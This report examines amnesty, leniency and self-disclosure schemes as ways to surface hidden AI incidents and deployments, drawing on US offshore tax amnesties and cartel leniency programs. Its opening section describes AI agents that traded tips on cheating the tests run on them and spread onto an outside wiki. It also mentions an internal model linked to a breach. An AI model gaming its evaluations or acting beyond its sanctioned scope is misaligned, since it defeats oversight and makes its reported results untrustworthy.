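# Amnesty and self-disclosure as ways to bring hidden AI deployments to light

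## Who hides AI systems and incidents, and when a promise of leniency changes the choice

Amnesties and self-disclosure policies promise lighter treatment to people or organizations that reveal what they have hidden. Tax offices, competition authorities and aviation regulators have long offered them, but proposals to extend them to artificial intelligence are more recent. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) suggested that AI developers could report incidents anonymously to a trusted third party, and *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) suggested shielding developers from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme.

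In May 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own, using software tools) belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began posting on DseWiki, a little-used German wiki for programmers. They traded tips on cheating in the tests that OpenAI was running on them. OpenAI officials knew of this for weeks and kept it quiet, according to two people familiar with the matter in Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026). Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the Reuters story. The company denies that its lawyers discouraged an investigation, and no US law required it to disclose the incident. A day after the Reuters story, it acknowledged that it had not disclosed the incident and promised a framework for reporting such behavior, according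 to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

### What stays hidden, and who knows

Incidents are the most familiar thing to hide. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count as an incident any event that caused harm or could have done so. Those that could have caused harm but didn't are near misses. In other fields, near misses are much more common than harmful incidents, and Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported incidents harmed nobody. Near misses are also the easiest incidents to hide, because no victim complains. Employees who read the company's logs know what happened. Outsiders sometimes see part of an incident without knowing what it belongs to. DseWiki's moderator, for example, was deleting the agents' pages in June, about three months before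 the public learned whose they were.

Insiders may also disagree with their employer about whether an AI incident happened. Amazon's cloud division wrote an internal report on a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 that involved its coding agent Kiro, but never published the report. The Financial Times got the information from four unnamed people, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Amazon blames a misconfigured access role, which it says could have caused the same trouble with any developer tool.

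An undeclared capability is something a model can do that its developer knows or suspects but has not disclosed to the authorities or the public. Undeclared capabilities matter most at frontier developers (also called labs in this report), the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Before a model is released, only the lab's staff and sometimes outside evaluators under contract can test it and learn what it can do. The lab Anthropic made such a capability public on April 7, 2026, when it disclosed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software (Ding 2026, *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*).

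An internal deployment is the use of an AI model inside the company that built it, often before or without public release. Hundreds of employees, and perhaps contractors, may use the model every day while people outside have no reason to suspect it exists. Outsiders sometimes learn of such a model through an accident. For example, OpenAI attributes the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, mainly to a research model it had used only internally.

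Shadow AI means AI tools that employees use for work without their employer's approval. The employer doesn't know about these tools, but the employee does, colleagues may, and the vendor has a record of the account. An employer that wants to find out has to persuade its staff to disclose them, much as a regulator has to persuade a company.

### The promises on offer

Governments, companies and employers use six main instruments to get hidden matters reported. These instruments differ in whom they protect and in who can grant the protection.

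| Instrument | What it is | Whom it protects, and from what | Who gives the protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesty | A time-limited offer to waive or cut penalties for past violations that the violator discloses before a deadline | The violator, from some or all of the official penalty | The government or employer that could impose the penalty |
| Standing self-disclosure policy | A permanent rule that rewards voluntary self-disclosure, which means telling an authority about one's own violation or incident before the authority finds it | The company that reports, from some or all of the official penalty | A regulator or prosecutor |
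| Leniency | A reduced or waived penalty for a member of a joint violation who confesses, usually the first to do so | The member who confesses, from the penalty that the others still face | A competition authority or prosecutor |
| Confidential reporting | A channel whose operator knows who reported and keeps the name from others | The reporter, from exposure and often from punishment | The operator of the channel, sometimes by agreement with a regulator |
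| Safe harbor for outsiders | A standing rule that research or reports meeting stated conditions will not lead to specified legal consequences | Researchers outside the company, from lawsuits or prosecution | The company that owns the system, or a government |
| Whistleblower protection | A rule against retaliating against a whistleblower, an insider who reports the organization's wrongdoing or danger to an authority or the public | The employee, from dismissal and other reprisals | Legislators and courts, and sometimes the employer by contract |

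The term "safe harbor" causes some confusion because writers on AI apply it to different groups. In *FLARE-AI* (2026), it means protection for good-faith security researchers who report flaws in somebody else's system. In the glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), it refers to what is in effect a standing self-disclosure policy. Organizations that find their own violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them can receive reduced penalties or immunity, except in certain serious or bad-faith cases.

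Anonymous reporting differs from confidential reporting in that only the reporter knows who made the report. Anonymity protects reporters more, but Wei and Heim point out that it can make a follow-up investigation difficult or impossible, because nobody knows whom to ask.

An amnesty's deadline is meant to force a decision, though people who expect another amnesty may wait for it. Leniency puts pressure on members of a group because any of them could confess first. According to *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026), immunity for the first to confess and severe sanctions for everyone else produce a race to confess. A lab that hides its own incident doesn't face this pressure because it has no accomplice who could confess first.

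### The choice as an inequality

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1991) sets out the basic reasoning. In its model, a violator who confesses always pays a penalty, while one who stays silent pays a different penalty only if the authority checks. Confessing makes sense when the penalty for it is no higher than the penalty for being caught multiplied by the chance of a check. With a fine of $1 million and a 10% chance of a check, that limit is $100,000. An authority that sets the penalty for confessing at exactly this amount leaves the incentive to offend unchanged and saves money, because it need not investigate the people who confess. Setting it lower increases the incentive to offend.

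Kaplow and Shavell count only the official penalty. Companies also face collateral costs: lawsuits, lost customers, a damaged reputation, a lost technical lead. With those included, a company that wants to lose as little as possible will disclose when

s + c < p(f + k)

where

- s is the penalty left after disclosure,
- c is the collateral cost of disclosing,
- p is the detection probability, the chance that the hidden matter will be found if its holder stays silent,
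- f is the full penalty, and
- k is the collateral cost of being caught.

Suppose a company has a 10% chance of being exposed by somebody else. If that happens, it would pay a $1 million fine (f) and lose another $100 million from lawsuits and lost customers (k). Silence therefore costs an average of 0.1 × $101 million, or $10.1 million. If disclosing would cost $20 million in lawsuits and lost customers (c), the company stays silent even when the regulator waives the fine completely (s = 0). If the detection probability rises to 25%, silence costs an average of $25.25 million, so disclosing at $20 million is cheaper.

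At a 25% chance of detection, the waiver makes no difference either. A company that disclosed and paid the whole fine would lose $21 million, less than the $25.25 million it would expect to lose by hiding. The full waiver changes this company's decision only if the detection probability is between about 19.8% and 20.8%. With or without the waiver, the company hides at any lower probability and discloses at any higher one. The width of that range is f/(f + k), the fine's share of the total cost of being caught, which here is about 1%.

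Swapping the two large numbers reverses the result. Suppose the fine is $100 million, the collateral cost of being caught is $1 million and the collateral cost of disclosing is $2 million (all invented again). Without a waiver, disclosing costs $102 million and being caught costs $101 million, so the company would stay quiet even if it were certain to be caught. With a full waiver, disclosing costs only $2 million, and the company comes forward once the probability of detection passes about 2%. Amnesty therefore suits a violator that mainly fears the official penalty, while waiving a small fine does little for a company that mostly fears its customers, its rivals and the plaintiffs' lawyers.

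The first set of figures also weakens a standard objection, that forgiveness invites new violations, because the company that discloses under a full waiver still loses $20 million.

In the DseWiki case, there was no US fine for staying silent that could be waived, so a promise of leniency would have had value only for any other laws the agents might have broken. By contrast, Nolan notes that the EU's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when it arrived.

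The instruments in the table change different terms of the inequality. Amnesties, self-disclosure policies and leniency all lower s, and leniency also raises p for everyone who has not yet confessed. Confidential reporting lowers c. Protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers raises p, because more people can safely look for what the company is hiding or talk about it, but it offers the company nothing.

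### What the costs look like in practice

Nobody has measured these quantities for AI incidents. The nearest evidence concerns cyberattacks, which companies can also hide. In *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne compare attacks that listed companies disclosed between 2010 and 2015 with attacks that companies hid and outsiders later discovered. Share prices fell by an average of 0.72% in the month after a prompt disclosure and 3.56% in the month after outsiders discovered a hidden attack. Part of this gap arose because companies hid the worse attacks, so it overstates any benefit of prompt disclosure.

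From the same gap, the three researchers estimate that managers disclose an attack when investors already see about a 40% chance that one has happened. That figure measures investors' suspicion, not the probability of detection, but it fits the inequality fairly well. So does their finding that the companies that disclosed had more stock analysts following them and so a higher chance of discovery.

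The effect of lawsuits is harder to determine. The researchers think lawsuits are probably the real reason companies stay silent, since suits follow almost automatically once a company discloses an attack. Yet companies in high-tech industries, where the risk of litigation is high, were more likely to disclose. The most likely explanation is that lawsuits make it expensive to disclose an attack but even more expensive to be caught hiding one. A regulator's waiver doesn't reduce either cost.

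For a lab, c also depends on what its rivals do. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* describes a collective action problem in which a developer that publishes its incidents looks worse than competitors that keep theirs secret, so no developer wants to go first. Ding's model adds a drawback specific to disclosing hidden capabilities. In the model, a lab has verifiable evidence that its AI can do something dangerous. Warning the public would let defenders patch the vulnerable software, but a rival may take the warning as a sign that the lab is ahead and speed up its own research. The further ahead the lab is, the more it loses when the rival speeds up, so in the model advanced labs withhold their findings more often. The rival doesn't always speed up, because if it did, so many advanced labs would keep quiet that a warning would no longer indicate a lead worth chasing. The model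 is theoretical, and Ding says public records cannot establish whether Anthropic's April announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. But if the mechanism is real, waiving a fine is least likely to persuade the labs with the most to declare.

### What the inequality leaves out

Ding's model includes a motive that the inequality omits. A lab may suffer from an industry-wide accident like everyone else, so it benefits from giving a warning that makes the accident less likely. That benefit offsets s and c, and if it is large enough, the lab will disclose without a promise of leniency.

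A larger gap is that the inequality assumes a company knows what it is hiding. Often it does not, and a promise of leniency cannot lead a company to disclose an incident it has not noticed. By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had listed 19 incidents on its public disclosure page. Most had occurred in May or June, and the company did not discover or disclose them until months later, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Four were added that week, all from June, and OpenAI had not noticed three of them until August or September. OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were by then working through tens of thousands of episodes of problematic model behavior, unnamed sources told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. Most so far are not known to have done any harm outside the companies, and some came from tests in which staff were trying to provoke misbehavior.

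Some of this ignorance may be deliberate. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI insurance, warns that firms and their insurers sometimes call lawyers before safety engineers and suppress investigation findings that could serve as evidence of negligence. It reports signs of this in cyber insurance and predicts the same in AI. A company that fears what an investigation would find has a reason not to investigate, and if it doesn't, it will have little to disclose even under generous terms.

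People within a company can also have different interests. Four people told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators wanted to look more widely at the agents' activity but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI disputes this account. Managers can also have private reasons to delay disclosure. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers were inclined to trade on undisclosed news of a cyberattack when they could choose whether to disclose it, and less likely to do so where state law clearly required a report. An offer of leniency that would benefit shareholders may therefore fail because the executive who has to accept it gains more by waiting.

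Other people disclose because they think they ought to. An engineer who believes the public should know about a dangerous model may speak up even if they suffer greatly for it, which no values of p and f would have predicted. Promises still matter to such people. Wei and Heim list fear of being identified, and of the reprisals that could result, among the main reasons individuals do not report.

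## Tax amnesties

Tax evaders fit the inequality better than AI labs do. A taxpayer who confesses to a hidden bank account deals privately with the tax office and usually has no customers or rivals to worry about, so the official penalty is most of what they stand to lose. Governments have also offered tax amnesties often enough for economists to study the results. The best-documented case is the offshore voluntary disclosure programs that the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) ran from 2009 to 2018.

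US citizens and residents owe tax on their worldwide income. If their foreign accounts together hold more than $10,000, they must also file a yearly Report of Foreign Bank and Financial Accounts (FBAR). US banks tell the IRS how much interest they pay each customer, but foreign banks generally did not do so before 2015. Someone who left a Swiss account off their tax return and did not report it on an FBAR therefore ran little risk of discovery. But the penalty for willfully failing to file an FBAR was up to $100,000 or half the account's balance, whichever was greater, for each year.

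### The terms

In 2009, a taxpayer who wanted to disclose hidden offshore accounts first contacted the IRS's criminal investigators. The investigators checked that the IRS was not already examining the taxpayer, that the money came from legal sources and that the disclosure was complete. The taxpayer then filed corrected tax returns and foreign bank account reports (FBARs) for 2003 to 2008, and paid the missing tax, interest, a penalty of 20% of that tax, and an "offshore penalty" of 20% of the accounts' highest total value in those years. In return, the IRS did not recommend prosecution and waived the FBAR penalties and its claims for earlier years.

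The IRS's *Voluntary Disclosure* (2009) gives the example of a taxpayer who has $1 million abroad earning $50,000 a year and has declared none of the interest for six years. Joining the program costs $386,000 plus interest, of which $260,000 is the offshore penalty. If the IRS finds the account first, the bill could reach about $2.3 million, nearly all of it FBAR penalties. Joining therefore costs less on average if the chance of detection is above about 17%, and the risk of prison lowers that threshold.

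The offshore penalty depended on the size of the account, not on how much tax its owner had evaded. Tax advisers called this "rough justice", according to *Offshore Tax Evasion* (2013), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress. The people who had evaded tax longest got the best deal. GAO compares an honest taxpayer and an evader who each put $1 million into a foreign account in 1986. By 2009 the evader has $3.1 million, pays about $993,000 to join the program, and ends up with roughly the same $2.1 million as the honest taxpayer. An evader who opened the account in 2004 pays $387,000 and is left with about $890,000, which is less than the original deposit and less than the honest taxpayer's $1.2 million.

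The terms became stricter with each round. The figures below come from GAO and from an IRS (2014) fact sheet.

| Round | Open | Years of back tax | Standard offshore penalty | Disclosures | Money collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | January to April 2003 | 4 | None | 1,321 | $200 million |
| 2009 | March to October 2009 | 6 | 20% | 15,000 | $3.4 to $4.1 billion |
| 2011 | February to September 2011 | 8 | 25% | 15,000 to 18,000 | $1.6 billion by mid-2014 |
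| 2012 | January 2012 to September 2018 | 8 | 27.5%, with 50% for some from 2014 | 12,000 by mid-2014 | No separate figure |

The ranges reflect differences between the two sources' figures. The 2011 figures probably differ because GAO's includes some 3,000 people who came forward after the 2009 deadline.

The 2009 and 2011 rounds were amnesties because they had deadlines. The 2012 round had none, which made it more like a standing self-disclosure policy, although the IRS reserved the right to change the terms or close it at any time. The procedure had also grown longer. Under the 2014 IRS rules, taxpayers first sent the investigators their names and their banks' names, then waited up to 30 days to hear whether they were eligible. They then had 45 days to send a disclosure letter. Once the investigators provisionally accepted the letter, taxpayers had 90 days to send eight years of returns,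 statements for every foreign account, and full payment.

When it announced the program's closure, the IRS (2018) reported that more than 56,000 participants had paid $11.1 billion in back taxes, interest and penalties since 2009, an average of about $198,000 each. Disclosures peaked in 2011 and fell to 600 in 2017. Another 65,000 people used a separate, cheaper procedure for taxpayers who might not have known about the rules. The money came disproportionately from large accounts. In the 2009 round, the median balance was about $570,000, but the roughly 6% of cases with penalties of $1 million or more accounted for about half of the offshore penalties.

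### Why people came forward

The IRS charged no offshore penalty in its 2003 round, and 1,321 people came forward. In 2009 it charged a penalty of a fifth of the account, yet more than ten times as many people did so. The 2009 round was open for twice as long, but the more important difference was probably that many account holders by then expected the IRS to learn their names.

In 2007, Bradley Birkenfeld, a banker at the Swiss bank UBS, told the US government that UBS was helping American clients hide income. The following year, a federal judge allowed the IRS to serve UBS with a "John Doe summons", a court order for information about taxpayers whose identities the IRS does not know. The government wanted details of about 52,000 accounts and obtained about 4,450 in an August 2009 settlement. The parties agreed to keep the criteria for selecting those accounts secret until the amnesty deadline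 had passed, so UBS's clients had to decide whether to come forward without knowing whether their accounts were included.

If the accounts on the list had been chosen at random, each account would have had about a 9% chance of being included, which is below the 17% at which the IRS's example taxpayer would save money by confessing. But the selection was probably not random, because observers widely believe that the list covered the richest and most blatant evaders. Clients with large accounts therefore had reason to think their chances of being listed were much higher than 9%.

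GAO's audit supports the view that UBS mattered. In a random sample of 30 cases with penalties of at least $1 million, 21 of the taxpayers had UBS accounts. Some of them had moved money to smaller Swiss banks in 2008, apparently hoping to stay hidden, before joining the program. IRS officials told GAO that publicity about the summonses was their most effective tool for increasing participation.

Each round also helped bring participants into the next one. Participants had to tell the IRS which banks and advisers had helped them, and the IRS used their answers to investigate other banks in Switzerland, Liechtenstein, Israel and India. One client's confession therefore made the IRS more likely to detect strangers who used the same bank. Cartel leniency creates similar pressure, but cartel members know who might confess.

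In 2014 the IRS raised the offshore penalty to 50% for anyone whose bank or adviser the government had already publicly identified as under investigation or cooperating. The higher rate applied to all of that person's hidden assets, including those at other banks. The IRS excluded anyone it already had specific evidence about from the program. Clients of a bank the government had not yet named therefore had a reason to come forward quickly, even though the program had no deadline.

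By then, automatic reporting was about to replace much of this investigative work. The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act, which Congress passed in 2010, pressed foreign banks to report their American customers' accounts to the IRS from 2015. The IRS cited better third-party reporting as one reason for closing the program.

### Quiet and partial disclosure

The offshore penalty gave people a reason to start obeying the law without joining the program. In a quiet disclosure, the taxpayer files corrected returns for past years, pays the tax and interest, and hopes the IRS will not ask why. The taxpayer in the IRS's example would pay about $126,000 plus interest this way, instead of $386,000. An even cheaper method is to report the account on this year's return as if it were new and pay nothing for past years. Neither method protects the taxpayer from prosecution or the full penalties.

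The IRS warned in 2009 that it would review corrected returns closely, but it had trouble finding quiet disclosures. It filtered corrected returns for signs of offshore income, large increases in tax, and late FBARs from countries with bank secrecy. It had the most success by accident, when staff were rerouting returns that participants in the 2011 round had sent to the wrong address and came across returns from people who had never joined. Together, these efforts turned up several hundred quiet disclosures.

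GAO tried a simpler search, listing everyone who had filed both a late or corrected tax return and a late or corrected FBAR for the years 2003 to 2008, then removing the participants in the 2009 program. That left 10,595 taxpayers, of whom 3,386 had done this for more than one year. Only an examination could show which of them were quiet disclosers, since some people correct their returns for unrelated reasons. The search also could not detect anyone who simply began reporting an old account. GAO suspected that many people had done this, because the number of taxpayers reporting a foreign account on their returns nearly doubled between 2007 and 2010, to 516,000. An official in the IRS's offshore office told GAO that he had not known of the increase.

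*Taxing Hidden Wealth* (Johannesen, Langetieg and colleagues, 2018) estimated the size of this group by linking confidential IRS data on FBARs, tax returns and participation in the programs. About 40,000 US residents a year disclosed foreign accounts for the first time from 2005 to 2008, and about 90,000 did in 2009. If 2009 would otherwise have looked like 2008, enforcement caused about 50,000 people to disclose accounts, worth about $100 billion in total. About 15,000 of them used the program. The other 35,000 or so came forward outside it, and most did not correct their earlier FBARs.

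Some of those 35,000 might have been honest taxpayers who had only just heard of the FBAR. To test this, the researchers measured how much people's reported investment income rose when they first disclosed an account, compared with people who had been reporting the same number of accounts all along. It roughly doubled among program participants, who had admitted evasion. It rose by about 63% among first-time filers outside the program, even though many of them had probably just opened their first foreign account. Their wages did not rise, and US banks had not reported most of the extra interest and dividends, so the money almost certainly came from abroad.

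People chose between the two routes much as the inequality predicts. About 45% of program participants disclosed a Swiss account, compared with fewer than 10% of those who came forward outside the program in response to enforcement. About 10% of the outside group disclosed accounts in the Cayman Islands, where the IRS had no comparable campaign, while hardly any participants did.

The extra disclosures raised annual tax revenue by an estimated $0.6 billion to $1.2 billion, most of it from quiet disclosers. However, the government did not collect the quiet disclosers' back taxes and penalties or learn what they knew about their banks. The $100 billion was only about a tenth of what Americans were thought to hold offshore. The study measures the combined effect of the summonses, the treaties and the program, so it cannot show how many people would have come forward without the offer of lighter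 penalties.

Partial disclosure means declaring some of what is hidden to protect the rest. A taxpayer might admit to a small account at a bank under investigation and leave out a larger one elsewhere. Johannesen and colleagues found signs of such selective reporting before the crackdown. Among people who had previously reported only foreign accounts worth less than $100,000, the number who reported one worth more than $1 million rose by 160% in 2009. The IRS responded by asking for more paperwork. Some applicants in 2009 had given almost no detail, so it surveyed them afterwards, and from 2011 it required account documents from the start. It also required a separate statement for each bank from applicants with at least $1 million abroad.

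### What an expected amnesty is worth

A standard objection to amnesties is that people who expect another one will hide more income now. Suppose a taxpayer owes $100,000. If they hide the income, there is a 50% chance that the tax office will catch them and they will pay $250,000. Hiding therefore costs $125,000 on average, so a taxpayer who cares only about money pays the tax.

Now suppose the taxpayer thinks there is a 50% chance that the government will hold an amnesty before any audit and let evaders settle for $60,000. The average cost of evading falls to $92,500 (half of $60,000 plus half of $125,000), which makes it cheaper than paying the tax. Evading is cheaper whenever they put the chance of an amnesty above about 38%. Some real amnesties are this generous. Austaxpolicy describes one in Indonesia that taxed repatriated assets at 5% or less, after earlier amnesties were announced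 in 1964, 1984 and 2008.

Charging at least the full tax removes this incentive, but another remains when the detection probability can change. Suppose it will be either 10% or 80%, with equal odds, and a taxpayer must decide whether to hide income before learning which. Without an amnesty, hiding the income costs $112,500 on average, more than the $100,000 tax, so they pay the tax. But if they can always confess later for $110,000, they can hide the income and wait to learn the probability. If it is 80%, they confess and pay $110,000. If it is 10%, they stay silent, which costs $25,000 on average. Hiding the income now costs $67,500 on average, less than the tax, even though confessing costs more than the tax. To remove this incentive, the government would have to charge at least $175,000 for a confession. Evaders facing an 80% risk would still confess, because staying silent would cost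 them $200,000 on average.

The second example is a simplified version of the model in *Voluntary Disclosure of Evaded Taxes* (Langenmayr, 2015). Taxpayers choose whether to evade, then learn how likely detection is, and then choose whether to confess. An evader who has learned nothing new has no reason to confess, because evasion was already the better choice when they began. Leaks and court cases bring many evaders into disclosure programs because they change how likely detection seems. In the model, a permanent offer to accept confessions increases evasion because taxpayers know they can evade first and confess later if detection turns out to be likely.

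Langenmayr tested that prediction on the 2009 US program by comparing American deposits in offshore banking centers with a combination of other countries' deposits, weighted to resemble the American ones before the program. American deposits rose relative to this benchmark, which Langenmayr takes as evidence of more evasion. Johannesen and colleagues call such evidence indirect, and one cannot tell from deposit totals whether the owners declared the money. Still, the test suggests that the IRS's offer encouraged some evasion, even as it brought in billions.

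Langenmayr nevertheless concludes that governments should offer self-disclosure, because it saves them the cost of tracing foreign accounts. A survey of German tax offices supported the assumption that these savings matter. Germany had been buying leaked bank data from former employees on a large scale since 2010, and Langenmayr used such purchases to estimate that one confession brought in about €38,000 to €51,000. The World Economic Forum's *Do tax evaders really blow the whistle on themselves?* (2015) argues from this research that a government should raise the fine for people who confess when it expects detection to improve. The IRS did roughly this when it raised its fine from 20% to 50%.

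### Can an amnesty work more than once?

Most economists who have studied short amnesties are less favorable. According to Langenmayr, one theoretical model predicted that such amnesties were unlikely to raise extra revenue, and James Alm and William Beck confirmed this in 1993 by analyzing tax receipts over time. An amnesty can look successful when it merely brings forward money that the government would have collected anyway. In *Tax Amnesties*, a review for the International Monetary Fund, Le Borgne and Baer (2008) found that the costs often exceed the benefits and that successful amnesties are the exception. They concluded that the best ones depended on stronger enforcement. Erdogdu (2022) adds that amnesties are unfair to people who paid on time and may therefore reduce later compliance, especially in countries with weak institutions, but concedes that this damage is hard to measure.

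Argentina is a difficult case for both supporters and critics of tax amnesties. Stella's *Do Tax Amnesties Work?* reports that the country had held more than one tax amnesty or moratorium by the end of the 1980s. It held more in 2009, from 2013 to 2015, and in 2016, when Argentines kept wealth worth about a third of annual output offshore. Tortarolo (2023) reports that the assets disclosed in these three rounds ranged from 0.5% to 21% of annual output, with the highest share in 2016. Londoño-Vélez and Tortarolo (2022), in *Revealing 21% of GDP in Hidden Assets*, found that declared foreign assets quadrupled, the richest 0.1% disclosed extensively, and the amounts subject to wealth tax and capital income tax more than doubled.

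Argentina's 2016 amnesty drew large disclosures, so repetition had not made amnesties useless there. Those disclosures also show how much the earlier rounds had missed. An evader who ignored the offers of 2009 and 2013 and escaped detection could still take the one in 2016, and anybody who noticed this has less reason to declare new income promptly.

Defenders of amnesties reply that one can work if it comes with a credible increase in enforcement. Evaders then have a reason to confess, and the government can plausibly say that the offer will not return, because it will soon be able to find them without help. The US programs support this argument, except that the IRS repeated its offer several times. It avoided rewarding people for waiting by making the terms worse. On its own $1 million example, the bill rose from $386,000 in 2009 to $553,000 under the 2014 terms, or $868,000 for a client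 of a bank that the government had already named. The 2011 round did introduce lower rates for small accounts, but the IRS let participants from 2009 claim those rates too. Whether an amnesty is the last one may therefore matter less than whether the next one will have worse terms.

### What carries over to AI

An authority that wanted AI developers to come forward could copy several parts of the US design: charge higher penalties for later disclosure, refuse anyone it had already caught, and ask each discloser for information that would help it find others. It should also expect quiet disclosure. A lab could fix a fault and start reporting new incidents without mentioning the old ones, much as 35,000 account holders did. The public would gain from the better reporting but would never learn about the earlier incidents.

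Other parts of tax amnesties depend on features of tax that AI mostly lacks. Tax is owed in dollars, so the IRS could set its penalty as a percentage of an account balance. Nobody can calculate what a lab owes for an undeclared capability or a near miss, so it is hard to tell whether an amnesty offer is generous or a disclosure is complete.

Account holders had also broken an existing law that required them to declare their accounts, so the IRS had a violation to forgive. US legislators would first have to create a similar duty to report incidents like the one on the German wiki. The EU's reporting rules are closer to the tax requirement, but they don't cover everything a lab might hide.

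The largest difference between hidden bank accounts and a lab's hidden models is in the records that outsiders hold. UBS had a list of its American clients, and a court could make it hand over part of that list. No outside company keeps a comparable record of what a lab's internal models can do or have done, though cloud providers, contractors and evaluators may each see part of the picture. Shadow AI is much closer to the tax case because the vendor has records and the employer can often find payments or network traffic. An employee who uses an unapproved chatbot therefore runs much the same risk of discovery as a UBS client did in 2009, while a lab with an unannounced model is more like an account holder before Birkenfeld talked.

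## Leniency for companies that confess to cartels and environmental violations

A cartel is a group of competitors that secretly agree to fix prices, rig bids or divide up customers. Every member can name the others and may have documents to prove it, but no outside institution has a list of members like the one UBS had of its American clients. Competition authorities exploit what members know by offering leniency to the first one that confesses, so each company has to worry that another will confess before it does.

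### The race to confess

The Antitrust Division of the US Department of Justice started its leniency program in 1978. In *Cornerstones Of An Effective Leniency Program*, Hammond (2004), then the division's director of criminal enforcement, wrote that the program received about one application a year for the next 15 years and exposed no international cartels. A company that confessed before an investigation began could escape prosecution, but prosecutors kept so much discretion that the company's lawyers could not predict the outcome.

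In 1993 the division made three changes:

- Leniency became automatic for a company that confesses before any investigation has begun and meets the program's conditions.
- Companies could now also apply after an investigation had begun.
- A company's automatic leniency now also covered all directors, officers and employees who come forward with it and cooperate.

Applications then rose nearly twentyfold, by Hammond's count, but GAO's *Criminal Cartel Enforcement* (2011) shows an uneven increase, with an average of about 11 applications a year from 1998 to 2002, 25 a year from 2003 to 2005, and only 4 in 2010.

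Only one company per cartel can get leniency. That company pays no criminal fine, and its cooperating executives stay out of prison. Hammond reports that several companies have missed out by days or hours. Latecomers can still plead guilty and earn a smaller fine by cooperating. They can't get full immunity, because then each member could safely wait until another confessed. The European Union is a little more generous to latecomers, cutting their fines by up to 50%.

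A company that has just discovered a price-fixing scheme rarely has a full confession ready. Its lawyers need time to read old emails and interview staff, and a rival could confess first. The division therefore gives the company a "marker", which holds its place at the front of the line for a limited period, commonly 30 days. Leniency becomes final only after the company admits a criminal violation, helps prosecute the other cartel members and compensates victims. By 2011 the division had revoked leniency only once, from the shipping company Stolt-Nielsen, which it accused of continuing to collude. According to GAO, a court dismissed the resulting charges because it found that the company had kept to the agreement. The ruling could reassure companies considering a confession, since it meant that prosecutors could not easily back out.

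Individuals can apply as well, so an employee may confess before the company does. Hammond gives the example of a secretary who tells the company's lawyers that her boss has been fixing prices. The other managers had nothing to do with it and would gladly fire him. But if they fire him and keep quiet, he can go to the division, get immunity and leave the company to face prosecution. Few individuals apply, and Hammond thinks the individual program matters mainly because it pushes companies to apply.

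The division also uses each case to find others. A company under investigation for one cartel can get immunity for a second by revealing it, along with a lower fine for the first. This offer, called Amnesty Plus, has no deadline. A company that knows of another cartel and hides it risks a harsher sentence. The chemical company Hoechst hid one and paid a $12 million fine on affected sales of $17 million. It would have paid no fine if it had reported the cartel. In 2004, more than half of the division's roughly 50 international investigations had begun with leads from an investigation of a separate market.

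### Did leniency reduce the number of cartels?

A rise in applications doesn't prove that leniency exposes cartels that would otherwise have stayed hidden, since some applicants confess because the authority is already close to catching them. Rhône-Poulenc's confession helped break up a worldwide vitamin cartel, but the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division had by then been investigating the vitamin industry for more than two years. According to the US Government Accountability Office, about half of the successful applications in the six fiscal years before 2004 concerned cartels unknown to the division. In the other half, leniency mainly helped the division prove what it already suspected.

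Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, tried to estimate the program's effect on hidden cartels as well. Nobody can count those, so he modeled how cartels form and how the authority discovers them, then tested the model's predictions on all US cartel charges from a 20-year period. If the program makes existing cartels easier to detect, discoveries should jump when it begins. If it also discourages companies from forming new cartels, discoveries should later fall because fewer cartels are left to find.

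Discoveries jumped after the program began, then fell back to roughly their old level. Miller still found the jump after accounting for the business cycle, the division's budget and the size of fines, according to *The future of leniency programmes* (Lapenta, 2023), a background note for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

The second step depends on the detection rate staying at its higher level. For example, suppose there are 100 hidden cartels and the authority finds 10% of them a year, or 10 cartels. Leniency raises the rate to 20%, so the authority finds 20. If discoveries later return to 10 and the rate is still 20%, only 50 hidden cartels remain, and the program has halved their number. But if the authority has become worse at finding cartels and the rate has fallen back to 10%, there are still 100. Lapenta adds that the method assumes discovered cartels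 resemble undiscovered ones. The evidence for better detection is therefore stronger than the evidence that fewer cartels formed.

### A two-firm game

Suppose Firm A and Firm B have colluded to fix prices. If both stay silent, each has a 20% chance of being detected and fined 100. The first to confess pays nothing and gives the authority enough evidence to fine the other. If both try to confess first, each has an even chance of succeeding.

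If Firm B stays silent, Firm A loses nothing by confessing and an average of 20 by staying silent. If Firm B confesses, Firm A loses an average of 50 by racing to confess first and 100 for certain by staying silent. Confessing is therefore best for Firm A whatever Firm B does, and the same is true for Firm B. Both confess and lose an average of 50 each, although they would have lost an average of only 20 each if they could have trusted each other to stay silent.

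Customers who were overcharged can also sue, and the competition authority's promise of leniency does not bind them. Suppose each firm, including one that confessed, must pay 60 in damages once the cartel is exposed. If Firm B stays silent, Firm A pays 60 if it confesses, but its expected cost is only 32 (20% of 160) if it stays silent too. Neither firm gains by being the only one to confess, so joint silence is stable.

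The table shows Firm A's average loss in both versions and in a third where the law cuts the first confessor's damages from 60 to 20.

| Damages | Firm A's choice | Loss if Firm B stays silent | Loss if Firm B confesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Stay silent | 20 | 100 |
| None | Confess | 0 | 50 |
| 60 for both firms | Stay silent | 32 | 160 |
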